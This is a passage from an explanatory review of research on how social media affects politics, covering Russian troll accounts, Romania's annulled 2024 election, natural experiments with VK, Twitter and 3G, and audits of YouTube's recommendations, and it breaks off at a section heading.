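Bail and colleagues had even less data. They used 1,239 Democrats and Republicans from Bail's earlier experiment on following the other side, surveyed in October and November 2017, and Twitter told them which participants had interacted with Russian accounts. About 19% had done so at some point, but only 44 people did so for the first time between the two surveys. The main analysis compared those 44 with 1,106 others and found no effect on six outcomes, including feelings about the other party. A simple comparison of groups that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about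 0.4 SD or larger. A second analysis covered more than two years and 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. It could have detected an effect about half that size, but it had only one outcome, a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

The people most likely to interact with the Russian accounts mostly followed accounts on their own side and were very interested in politics. Bail and colleagues suggest that the campaign failed to polarise people because it mostly reached those who were already polarised. That fits the evidence from 2016, but there are hints to the contrary. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper in which users changed how often, and in what tone, they tweeted after the company's bots contacted them, though this finding is correlational.

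Neither Twitter study covers the company's activity on Facebook and Instagram or the theft and release of Democrats' emails. The hacking may have mattered more than the posts, because it led to newspaper and television stories that reached nearly every voter.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. On 4 December the president's office released intelligence files describing a TikTok campaign for him, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The Washington Examiner's *Romania makes history overturning election due to allegations of foreign interference online* calls Romania the first country to overturn a result over alleged foreign meddling through social media.

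There is good evidence of a covert campaign. VSquare, an investigative outlet covering central Europe, reports that the files described more than 25,000 TikTok accounts and $381,000 in payments. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists three methods that journalists and intelligence agencies identified. Networks of accounts generated fake engagement, which pushed Georgescu into TikTok's search suggestions. Small influencers took part in an undisclosed campaign that praised an unnamed ideal candidate. Supporters also funded and amplified political content with the gifts that viewers can send during livestreams.

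TikTok has since confirmed part of this. It removed a network of 27,217 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR, according to VSquare. The accounts had 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three each on average, so they can hardly have reached many voters directly. But their fake engagement could have led TikTok to show Georgescu's videos to other people. TikTok denied a Romanian security council's charge that it had given him preferential treatment (Fortune, 2024).

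It is less clear who ran the campaign. VSquare found in May 2025 that Russian involvement was still unproven. Ernst notes in *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* that companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the influencers.

Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign moved. The usual evidence is Georgescu's rapid rise, from 5% to 23% in three weeks according to the intelligence files. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate* puts him at 1% in polls a month before the vote, and polls that disagree so much may have missed many of his supporters. Voters had other reasons to choose him, too. RFE/RL mentions anger over inflation and corruption, and Good Authority, a site where political scientists write, points to his religious messages. He won 31% of voters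 aged 18 to 24 and 8% of those over 65. We would expect this pattern if TikTok won him votes, but also if young people were angrier and happened to use TikTok.

The multiplication method is inconclusive here. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) reports that Georgescu reached 1.4 billion total views on TikTok. If those views had won votes at the same rate as views of American presidential advertisements in Meta's 2020 experiment, 0.35 votes per 1,000 views, they would have brought him about 490,000 votes, or roughly 5% of the 9.4 million cast. He finished less than four points ahead of the third-place candidate, so those votes would have been enough to put him in the run-off.

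Every number in that calculation is uncertain. Many of the views may have come from bots or people abroad, and genuine supporters produced others that would have happened without any covert campaign. The interval around the American estimate includes zero, and the estimate comes from a race between two of the most famous people in the country. An unknown candidate in a crowded first round gains more from being seen, because people can't vote for someone they have never heard of. The calculation can't establish that TikTok put Georgescu in the run-off, but it is a reason not to assume that American null results also hold for a race like his.

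The legal case for the annulment did not depend on whether votes had changed, because a court can punish hidden campaign spending even if it changed none. Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*, reports that in November 2026 Romania's current president, Nicușor Dan, attributed the annulment to undeclared campaign spending. According to ACTMedia's *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (2026), he then clarified that the decision did not rest directly on Russian interference, although there may have been attempts.

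### Falsehoods made with AI

When Romania held the election again in May 2025, Refute, a London company that tracks disinformation, counted about 32,500 TikTok videos with slogans promoting Georgescu or AUR's leader, George Simion. *Romanian diaspora targeted by large-scale TikTok operation ahead of presidential runoff* reports that many were inauthentic copies and some were AI-generated. The count doesn't show how many people watched the videos or what they did next. Simion lost the run-off to Dan, but he might have lost by more without the videos.

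Generative AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give voters more time to watch them. AI-made posts would therefore increase the total effect only if they displaced harmless content or persuaded people better than older falsehoods did. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on AI-written messages and chatbots mainly tested persuasion. The covert chatbot, which was closest to everyday use, changed opinions very little. None of the experiments tested fabricated videos in a real campaign, and apparently no one has measured how such videos affect votes.

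### Harm without persuasion

*Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a review of experiments, describes "belief echoes", in which a false claim continues to affect people's attitudes after they have accepted that it is false. A survey that counts only false beliefs would miss any harm done this way, which matters for the estimates in this section.

Fake news may also make people distrust real news. Allcott and Gentzkow argue that if readers can't tell invented stories from reported ones, they will become more sceptical of both, and publishers will have less reason to pay for accurate reporting. This prediction comes from an economic model and is hard to test. American trust in the mass media had been falling for years before 2016, and Allcott and Gentzkow say the decline could be both a cause and a consequence of fake news.

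Eady and colleagues raise the possibility that the Russian campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Many people concluded that Trump's presidency was illegitimate, and that mistrust may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Such an effect would reach people who never saw a Russian post, so multiplying the number of exposures by the persuasive effect of each one would not capture it. It also gives journalists and politicians a reason to be careful about announcing that a foreign campaign swung a vote.

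Romanian authorities went much further than announcements and cancelled the 2024 presidential election. Parvu, an election specialist, told Swissinfo that the annulment set off a new crisis of trust, in which Romanians' existing distrust of politicians spread to the electoral process. The AUR party has used this distrust to its advantage. *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Rachieru, 2026) describes the party's report of more than 400 pages, published in November 2026, on how the state annulled the votes of 9.4 million citizens. President Dan had promised an official account, but *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul* (Ionescu, 2026) reports that in September he was still explaining why he had not published it.

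## Using outages, rollouts and bans as natural experiments

To measure an effect that reaches people who never saw a post, researchers have to compare whole towns, regions or countries. They cannot randomly choose which towns get a social network, but accidents sometimes spread a platform unevenly for reasons that have little to do with politics. Researchers use these accidents as natural experiments.

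### When an accident can replace a lottery

An outage, rollout or ban can substitute for random assignment if it changes people's exposure to social media, affects politics only through that change, and occurs in places that would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest. Suppose a storm cuts off a town's internet and blocks the roads to its polling stations in the week before an election, and turnout falls. The fall provides little evidence about the internet's effect, because the blocked roads could also have caused it.

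Outages caused by technical faults rarely have anything to do with politics, but most last only hours, so they can reveal only quick changes in how people act. They are better suited to studying hate crimes, which police record by day, than opinions that form over years. Rollouts last much longer, but the company chooses where to begin. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention research that used Facebook's gradual spread across college campuses to estimate its effect on mental health, and warn that a non-random rollout can distort such estimates. For example, if students at the first colleges were already unusual, that could explain a difference in mental health between those colleges and others. Bans are sudden and can last, but governments usually impose them for political reasons.

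### Instrumental variables: dividing one gap by another

In an invented example, a new social network books stalls at 200 summer fairs to sign people up, and rain washes out half of the fairs. Five years later, 30% of adults in the dry towns use the network, against 20% in the wet ones. Turnout in the local election is 42% in the dry towns and 40% in the wet ones. The weather moved use by 10 points and turnout by 2, so:

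effect of use = gap in the outcome ÷ gap in use = (42 − 40) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.2

Each extra percentage point of adults on the network raises turnout by 0.2 points. Economists call the rain an instrument and the method instrumental variables. The deactivation studies used the same calculation, dividing the difference between the groups by the fall in use. Comparing towns with many users to towns with few, without using the rain, would bring back the selection problem.

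The division also magnifies mistakes. If the rain had also cancelled a popular candidate's speeches and lowered turnout in the wet towns by 1 point, only 1 point of the gap would have been due to the network, and the true effect would be 0.1. If the rain had changed use by only 1 point, the same mistake would have inflated the estimate by 1 point. An accident that barely changes exposure is a weak instrument. Researchers test for this with the F-statistic, which measures how strongly the accident predicts use. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10.

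### A Russian network and the protests of 2011

In December 2011 Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, asked whether VK, Russia's largest social network, had increased participation in the protests. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to join through an online forum. They told friends and relatives in their home towns, so VK spread early in the places Durov's fellow students came from.

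The instrument was the number of students born within about two years of Durov that each city had sent to the university. The data covered 625 cities, excluding Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The team had no admissions records, so it inferred the numbers from profiles on Odnoklassniki, a rival network. A city that sent 10% more students in Durov's cohort had 1.3% to 1.4% more VK users by the summer of 2011. The researchers estimated that having 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. In an average city, that means about 50 more protesters for every 1,000 extra users.

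The strongest threat to this inference is that cities that send students to an elite university differ from other cities. They may be better educated or more liberal, and might have protested anyway. The researchers therefore held constant the number of students each city had sent in the cohorts just older and just younger than Durov's, which left only the differences between cohorts. In all but one case a city had sent fewer than 40 students in a cohort, so much of that variation was probably due to chance.

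They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. VK use in 2011 did not predict protests from before VK existed, including those in the late Soviet years. Of 39 tests on earlier election results, one was significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. They then repeated the first step for 62 other Russian universities. Only four had a stronger link with later VK use than Durov's cohort, and two of those were in Saint Petersburg, where students may also have heard of VK early.

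VK seems to have helped people organise more than it changed their minds. Of the 133 cities with protests, 87 had VK groups or events set up to organise them. Before the election, most political posts on VK were neutral, and many were jokes. Where users were split more evenly between VK and Facebook, fewer people protested, at least in larger cities. Such a split makes organising harder, but it should have mattered little if information alone brought people out, because both networks carried news of the fraud.

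Simply comparing cities, without the instrument, gives an effect of only 0.6 percentage points for 10% more users. The researchers suggest that people drawn to VK may have been less inclined to protest, or that VK had a larger effect in the cities where the students made the most difference to its uptake. But we would also expect a large gap between the two estimates if Durov's cohort had influenced protest by some route other than VK.

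### Fifty-eight cities in the wrong place

*Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023) reported that a coding mistake had given 58 of the 625 cities the wrong coordinates. These errors mattered because the original analysis controlled for each city's straight-line distance to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the instrument barely predicted VK use. A 10% larger cohort was now associated with only about 0.3% more VK users, and the F-statistic fell from 11 to 0.7.

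The link between Durov's cohort and protest hardly changed, but the team was now dividing it by a much smaller number, so the estimate jumped to about 21 percentage points for a 10% increase in users. The confidence interval included every value the researchers' software tested.

They argue that the problem is technical, because the two corrected distances are almost perfectly correlated (0.98) and a regression cannot easily separate two such similar controls. They report that the instrument becomes strong again if they add random noise to one distance or use only one of them, although in the latter case the F-statistic ranges from 7.8 to 11.7. They prefer to replace straight-line distances with driving distances, since students probably travelled by road. This gives an F-statistic of 14 and an estimate that 10% more VK users raise the chance of a protest by 4.3 percentage points, with an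 interval from 1.6 to 11.6.

The figures in the correction give some reason to doubt that the problem is only technical. When two controls duplicate each other, a regression usually estimates both poorly. Here, both distances predicted VK use strongly, each with a coefficient several times its standard error. Together they indicate that VK was more popular in cities that were closer to Saint Petersburg relative to Moscow, as we might expect of a network founded there. Such cities may also have sent more students to the university. Adding noise to a distance obscures this real difference between cities.

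The cities that sent more of Durov's contemporaries had more protests, whichever distances the team used. How much of that difference came through VK is less certain than the original paper suggested. The researchers also chose driving distances after the first correction had failed, which is reasonable but justifies less confidence than a method fixed in advance.

The correction also weakened the surprising finding that VK use increased support for the government. In the original paper, 10% more users added 1.5 percentage points to Vladimir Putin's vote share in 2012. The corrected figure is 1.0 point, with an interval from almost zero to 3.4. The survey evidence in both versions showed no growth in the number of people strongly opposed to the government, so there is little sign that VK polarised Russians.

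### Twitter's launch party and Trump's vote

*The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses a similar accident in the United States. Twitter launched in March 2006 and grew slowly until March 2007, when it ran an advertising campaign at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. The campaign quadrupled the platform's growth rate, according to the same researchers' VoxEU summary, *How Twitter affected 2016 presidential election*. People who had attended the festival kept using Twitter when they returned home, and their counties stayed ahead in Twitter use for years because a network becomes more useful as friends join.

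Fujiwara and colleagues found that Twitter lowered the Republican vote share in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They estimate that 10% more Twitter users in a county reduced Trump's share by about 0.2 percentage points. Twitter had little effect on elections to Congress or on earlier presidential elections. The researchers suggest that Twitter's fairly liberal content persuaded some moderate voters to reject Trump, based on surveys, primary results and the text of millions of tweets.

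An obvious concern is that people who travel to a technology and music festival come from young, urban, liberal counties, which may have been moving left anyway. To address this, the researchers compared counties whose festival-goers joined Twitter around the 2007 event with counties whose festival-goers had joined before it. They also checked that the variation they used was unrelated to election results from before Twitter existed. The null result for Congress helps too, because Republican candidates for Congress should also have lost votes if these counties had simply been drifting left. But it doesn't rule out that these counties disliked Trump in particular for reasons unrelated to Twitter. Many educated areas turned against him in 2016, and no test on earlier elections could have detected that.

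The 2023 experiment on X's feed found that the algorithm moved people to the right politically when they started using it. This is compatible with the county study's result, because that study measures the effect of having more people on Twitter, while the feed experiment compares two ways of ordering posts for people already there.

### Difference-in-differences: subtracting one change from another

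Sometimes researchers have data from before and after a platform or technology arrived. In another invented example, the north of a country gets fast mobile internet in 2012 and the south does not. Between 2011 and 2013, confidence in the government falls from 50% to 44% in the north and from 55% to 53% in the south.

effect = change where it arrived − change elsewhere = (44 − 50) − (53 − 55) = −4 points

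This method, called difference-in-differences, compares each region with its own past, so the 5-point gap between the regions in 2011 doesn't affect the result. The 2-point fall in the south represents the effect of whatever was happening across the whole country, such as a recession.

The result is right only if confidence in the north would also have fallen by 2 points without the internet. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether confidence in the two regions changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but the trends could still have diverged in 2012 for some other reason, such as a corruption scandal in the north.

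### Mobile internet and trust in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, applied this method to 116 countries. 3G was the first generation of mobile networks that let people browse freely and watch video on their phones, and it reached different regions at different times. The researchers combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions between 2008 and 2017. They compared how views of the government changed where 3G spread quickly and where it spread slowly, holding constant factors such as income and unemployment.

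They also studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries. Over the decade, the share of people with 3G coverage rose by 39 percentage points in the average region worldwide and by 53 points in the average European region. The table shows the effects of increases of these sizes.

| Outcome | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the national government, worldwide | −2.5 (from 51%) |
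| The same, among rural residents | −3.5 (from 54%) |
| Belief that corruption is widespread in government | +1.4 (from 77%) |
| Vote for the governing party, Europe | −4.7 |
| Vote for right-wing populists, Europe | +4.6 |
| Vote for left-wing populists, Europe | +3.6 |
| Turnout, Europe | −2 |

Mobile companies choose where to build, so the main concern is that 3G reached regions where something else was already changing people's views. The researchers looked at 452 regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points in a single year. Government approval fell right after the jump, with no clear decline before it. But this check could reliably detect an earlier decline only if its yearly size was at least about half that of the drop, so it can't rule out a slower decline.

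Other checks make it less likely that such a slide explains the whole effect. Guriev and colleagues found that the older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, did not reduce government approval. 3G also had no effect on confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves. When the team compared only regions of the same country in the same year, the effect was smaller but remained significant for five of six measures of approval.

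The team also used lightning as an instrument. Lightning strikes cause power surges that damage telecommunications equipment and make it more expensive to maintain, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with frequent strikes. This method gave estimates that were in the same direction and somewhat larger. It would mislead if approval followed different trends in places with frequent lightning for some other reason, so the researchers allowed for different trends in regions with more desert or mountains, and in more densely populated ones. The finding that mobile internet lowered approval of governments on average is among the better supported in this field.

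### When a government pulls the plug

In May 2017 Ukraine ordered internet providers to block VK and other Russian sites as a defence against Russian propaganda. *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (2022), by the political scientist Yevgeniy Golovchenko, found that activity on VK fell, including among users with pro-Russian sympathies, although users could legally get round the block. That is good evidence that a ban can change exposure, but the study measured activity on the platform, so it doesn't show whether Ukrainians changed their opinions or votes. People who left VK could also have found similar material elsewhere.

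Brazil's suspension of X shows how difficult the later links are to test. A Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, blocked the platform at the end of August 2024 over its refusal to remove accounts and appoint a legal representative. The block lasted until 8 October, so it covered the first round of the local elections on 6 October. However, everyone in the country lost X at once, so no Brazilian region could serve as a comparison.

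Brazil's suspension of X is a poor test of how the platform affects votes, though it could show what people do when a platform disappears. A researcher could compare towns that had many X users with towns that had few, before and after the suspension. But towns with many users are probably richer and more urban, and their votes might have changed between elections even without the ban. The ban also became a political issue itself, and supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro rallied against the judge who ordered it. A change in their votes could therefore reflect anger about the ban, even among people who had never used X. Many users also moved to Bluesky within days.

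### Protest and distrust are not always harms

By the standard set out at the start, falling trust in an election is a harm when the count was fair, but the count in Russia in 2011 was not. Enikolopov and colleagues cite research in which the ruling party won 36% of the vote at polling stations with a randomly assigned independent observer, against 47% elsewhere. If VK helped people protest against the unfair count, most democrats would consider that a benefit. Around 2010, optimists hoped that social media would be a "liberation technology" and speed up democratisation, as Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) recall in a chapter also titled *Social media and protest participation*.

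The protests in Russia faded in 2012 without tangible results, and the authorities charged more than 30 people after clashes in Moscow. Whether a network helps protesters also depends on who runs it. Durov refused when Russia's security service asked him to block opposition groups in 2011, but he lost control of the company in 2014. A platform that makes organising easier will also help people with worse causes.

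The loss of trust in governments raises the same question. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G reduced approval of the government only where the government did not censor the internet, and reduced it more where the government controlled the press. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval. Corruption scandals also raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G. These findings suggest that people were learning something true about their governments, and a government has no claim to have been harmed if it loses support because voters find out what it has done.

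Accurate information about the government can't fully explain the European results, because it should have helped all opposition parties, and only the populist ones gained from 3G. The researchers say they lack the data to test whether false stories played a part. They describe how false claims spread through WhatsApp in support of Bolsonaro's 2018 campaign, but one example doesn't show how common this is. The European results therefore leave open whether 3G informed these voters or misled them.

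### Older and newer democracies

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found in their review that results differed between political systems. Political participation and the use of political information often increased in autocracies and newer democracies. Falling trust, growing populism and rising polarisation were more pronounced in established democracies.

One explanation for the difference between countries is that a platform adds more information where the state controls the news. An established democracy already has newspapers and parties that criticise the government, so its citizens have less to learn from a feed. But most of the studies are correlational, and researchers may look for protest in autocracies and for polarisation in the United States. The difference could then be partly due to what they chose to measure.

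The 3G study's results on trust point the other way. The study used the same survey questions in 116 countries, and found that confidence in government fell most where governments controlled the press and rose in a few of the least corrupt countries, which are mostly established democracies. The review counts any loss of trust as harmful, so it can't distinguish people discovering that their government is corrupt from people losing trust in a sound one. How governments behave seems to matter more for confidence in them than how old the democracy is. None of the natural experiments described here is a comparable worldwide study of polarisation.

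### What comparing places can show

A comparison of cities measures what happens when more people in one place join a platform over several years, whereas a deactivation study measures the effect of a few people leaving a platform their friends still use. The comparison includes effects on people who never open an account but hear about a protest from a neighbour who did. It also follows the platform's spread instead of inferring its effects from a few weeks of withdrawal. VK had been spreading for five years when the protests began, and the effect on protest appeared only in cities where roughly a quarter of the population used it, a threshold that an experiment on scattered individuals could not have found.

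However, comparisons between places miss any effect that reaches all of them equally. If Twitter changed how national television covered Trump, viewers in every county would have seen that coverage, and comparing counties would not reveal its effect. These studies therefore estimate how having more Twitter users affects a county relative to others, which may be very different from Twitter's effect on the whole country.

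These studies also can't show which feature of a platform is responsible. 3G brought Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and newspaper websites to the same phones in the same years, and the comparison with 2G rules out only calls and texts as the cause. The Twitter study can't separate the effect of how posts were chosen from the effect of who wrote them. The VK study comes closest to isolating a mechanism, because it has evidence on users split between two networks, but it doesn't test ranking. A regulator deciding whether to require a chronological feed would learn little from any of these studies and would need to look at the experiments on feeds.

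## Testing radicalisation and political violence

The most serious charge against social media is that it leads people to violence. This is also the hardest charge to test, because so few people commit political violence. If 1 person in 100,000 commits an act of political violence in a year, and exposure to extremist posts doubles that rate, a year-long trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

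Over a year, a control group of that size would contain about 24 violent people and the treatment group about 48. Chance makes a count of rare events vary by roughly its square root, so the standard error of the gap is √(24 + 48), or about 8.5. The gap of 24 is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. A result must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger than that gives the study an 80% chance of a significant result. If exposure raised the rate by a fifth instead of doubling it, each group would need about 43 million people.

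The 2020 Facebook deactivation study measured the effect of five extra weeks off the platform on 19,857 participants. At the rate assumed here, researchers would have to run it about 50 times to expect a single violent participant. People planning an attack would also probably not volunteer. Yet an effect that no trial could detect might still do serious harm nationally, because doubling the rate among 200 million adults would mean 2,000 more violent people a year.

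Researchers get round this in two ways. Some study things that are more common than violence, such as what people believe or watch. Others look for changes in records of attacks across a whole country.

### From belief to violence

*Understanding the Content, Context, and Impact of Far‐Right Extremist Propaganda Disseminated Online*, a plan for a research review, separates the radicalisation of opinion from the radicalisation of action. Surveys often measure something between the two, which is support for violence by others. Someone can, for example, believe that one race should rule a country without wanting anyone to fight for it.

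Extremist beliefs and support for violence only weakly predict violent acts. Suppose, for illustration, that in a country of 200 million adults, 10% hold an extremist belief, 2,000 people commit political violence in a year, and 3% of adults say in a survey that they support it. Even if every attacker held the belief and supported violence, only 1 in 10,000 believers and 1 in 3,000 supporters would act that year. An experiment that cut support for violence by a tenth might prevent 200 attackers from acting, or none if the people who changed their minds would never have acted. Some people also join in violence out of loyalty to friends or for excitement, without firm beliefs.

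The feed experiments that asked about support for partisan violence found no detectable change. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, looked instead for people whose views had changed a lot. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking, for example, whether they would keep supporting an organisation that fought for their beliefs about abortion if it sometimes resorted to violence. They also had a year of the participants' YouTube viewing. The 52 people who had become much more extreme and had enough viewing on record watched videos with 13% more language of grievance and 6.8% more angry language than the 286 whose views had stayed roughly the same.

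This is a correlation, and angry people may choose angry videos. The researchers also picked out the 52 using whichever of each participant's scores on two issues had risen more. If people's answers only vary at random, the larger of two changes will be positive about three times in four, so some of the 52 had probably not changed their views at all. Their viewing became less angry over the year in which their views supposedly hardened, which weakens the case that the videos were driving the change.

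### Following YouTube's recommendations

YouTube has faced more accusations of radicalising people than any other platform. The company has said that its recommendations drive 70% of viewing time, and in 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that they kept offering people a more extreme version of whatever they had just watched. Researchers call this a "rabbit hole". They distinguish it from a "filter bubble", in which the recommended videos match the viewer's opinions without getting more extreme.

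*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to measure radicalisation on the platform. The researchers sorted political channels into groups, including the "Intellectual Dark Web" of contrarian academics and podcasters such as Joe Rogan, the "Alt-lite", which flirted with white-supremacist ideas while denying that it held them, and the "Alt-right", which embraced them. Using more than 72 million comments, they found that people who had at first commented only on the milder channels regularly went on to comment on Alt-right ones, and made up a significant share of the commenters there.

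That is good evidence that people moved, but it doesn't show what moved them. The researchers also collected more than 2 million YouTube recommendations and found that a viewer could reach Alt-right videos only through recommended channels, not recommended videos. They collected these without any viewing history, so the recommendations weren't personalised to what someone had watched.

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts by having each one watch 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. Every account then opened the homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times. The homepage clearly reflected the training. Its top recommendation was very right-wing for 65.5% of the accounts trained on very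 right-wing videos, and very left-wing for 58% of those trained on very left-wing videos.

Following the recommendations further made little difference to how extreme the videos were. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average score of the like-minded videos shown to the most right-wing accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail. The share of recommendations from channels listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic grew but never passed 2.5%. Even so, up to 40% of the most right-wing accounts got at least one such recommendation. The two figures are compatible because 20 recommendations with a 2.5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40). The lists were broad, and included the Intellectual Dark Web and a category for socialists.

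Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, reviewed seven studies of extremist material and found that six implicated the recommendation system. One study found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism. But most audits show only that recommendations can lead to such videos. An automated account that always accepts the next video can't show whether people follow those recommendations, or whether they would have found the same videos without them.

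### What people would have watched anyway

Browsing panels record what real people do online. In 2021, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published a study of one that covered more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. On average, people did not watch more radical YouTube videos over the months or during a session. Those who did watch them tended to visit similar sites elsewhere, and between 36% and 41% of the views came from links outside YouTube. This suggests that viewers already had a taste for these videos before they came to YouTube. But the researchers could see only what people clicked on, not what YouTube offered them.

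Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and the recommendations shown beside them. The extension also recorded whether participants subscribed to the channels they watched, which is a reasonable sign that they wanted those channels' videos. Only 6% watched anything from a channel that experts had classed as extremist. About 0.6% of participants, roughly seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels, and 85% of the views came from people who already subscribed to at least one of them.

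The researchers then defined a rabbit hole by adding one condition at a time. Here, "alternative" channels are those that try to make discredited views respectable.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
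| The person did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

These numbers are tiny as a share of viewing, but 3% of American adults would be more than 7 million people. The extension also missed everything watched on phones, and Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. They found that viewers' hostility to women in 2018 strongly predicted how much they watched. Their model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for the least hostile people and 383 minutes for the most hostile. That looks like selection, but many of these people had probably been using YouTube for years by 2018, so the site could have increased the hostility that the survey recorded.

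Neither panel shows what a particular person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built a stand-in for that missing case. Four automated accounts began by watching the same 60 videos that a real person had watched, in the same order, so YouTube knew the same things about all four. One account then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The others dropped the history and took what YouTube offered. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, another picked from the sidebar at random, and the last picked from the homepage at random. The comparison is:

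person's own preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendations supplied

Accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the people they were compared with, the opposite of what we would expect if recommendations were pushing people to the extremes. The study used the histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched mostly far-right news. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers, and there was hardly any for centrists. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to mainstream videos. After about 30 videos, far-right suggestions had largely disappeared from the sidebar, though a few remained on the homepage.

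This method separates recommendation from choice more cleanly than any other in the YouTube research, but "preference" in the equation includes everything that the person brought to those 60 videos. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right channels, the method would count that taste as the person's own. A real viewer can also pick the most extreme video from a list of 20 suggestions that are mild on average, which the accounts following a fixed rule would seldom do.

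### The site that nobody can test any more

YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" material, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. That June it said that people were watching half as much of this material through recommendations, and in December it reported a 70% fall for recommended channels that people did not subscribe to. No outsider has checked those numbers. The bots, Chen's panel and Haroon's audit all date from after the change. Even Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations between May and July 2019, months after YouTube announced the change.

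Their results therefore describe the site after it was changed. If the critics of 2018 were right about the old site, the most susceptible viewers may already have subscribed to extremist channels by 2020, and a study of that year would have counted them as people who had sought those channels out. Hosseinmardi's 2021 study used panel data going back to 2016 and found no drift towards radical videos on average. It is the best evidence about the old system, but its data don't include the videos the site recommended, and nobody can recreate the old site to collect them.

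Experimenters can, however, build a worse algorithm than the present one and measure its effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, copied YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video, then chose each next one from four suggestions, watching up to five videos. The researchers randomly gave some people balanced lists, with two suggestions on each side of the issue, and others slanted lists, with three suggestions that agreed with the video they had just seen. Because the type of list was assigned at random, participants' choices of video could not bias the comparison between the groups.

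The slanted list raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of those that conservatives chose by 12 points. Across three experiments, most of its effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, although the studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one experiment, the slanted list moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. A fourth experiment gave people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and the increase made no difference. The four experiments included 8,883 people in total.

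Participants watched for about 23 minutes, so the experiments can't show what years of viewing do. Liu and colleagues also avoided white nationalism, Islamist propaganda and vaccine scepticism because showing them would have raised serious ethical problems. A null result on the minimum wage is therefore some reassurance about ordinary politics, but weak evidence about whether a lonely teenager who watches neo-Nazi videos every night will become a neo-Nazi.

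All these designs also treat the supply of videos as fixed and leave out how one viewer's clicks change what the next one sees. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested this feedback effect with several hundred people on their own small news site. People with extreme views were more likely to highlight articles. When the ranking rewarded highlighting and kept left and right apart, the articles that extreme readers liked rose up the list, and moderate readers then clicked on them more often. D'Ignazi and colleagues say the study, which measured clicks, doesn't assess whether anyone's opinions changed.

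These tests mostly count against the claim that YouTube turns large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists, but none has refuted the smaller claim that it helps a few people already inclined towards extremism find more extremist material.

### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees

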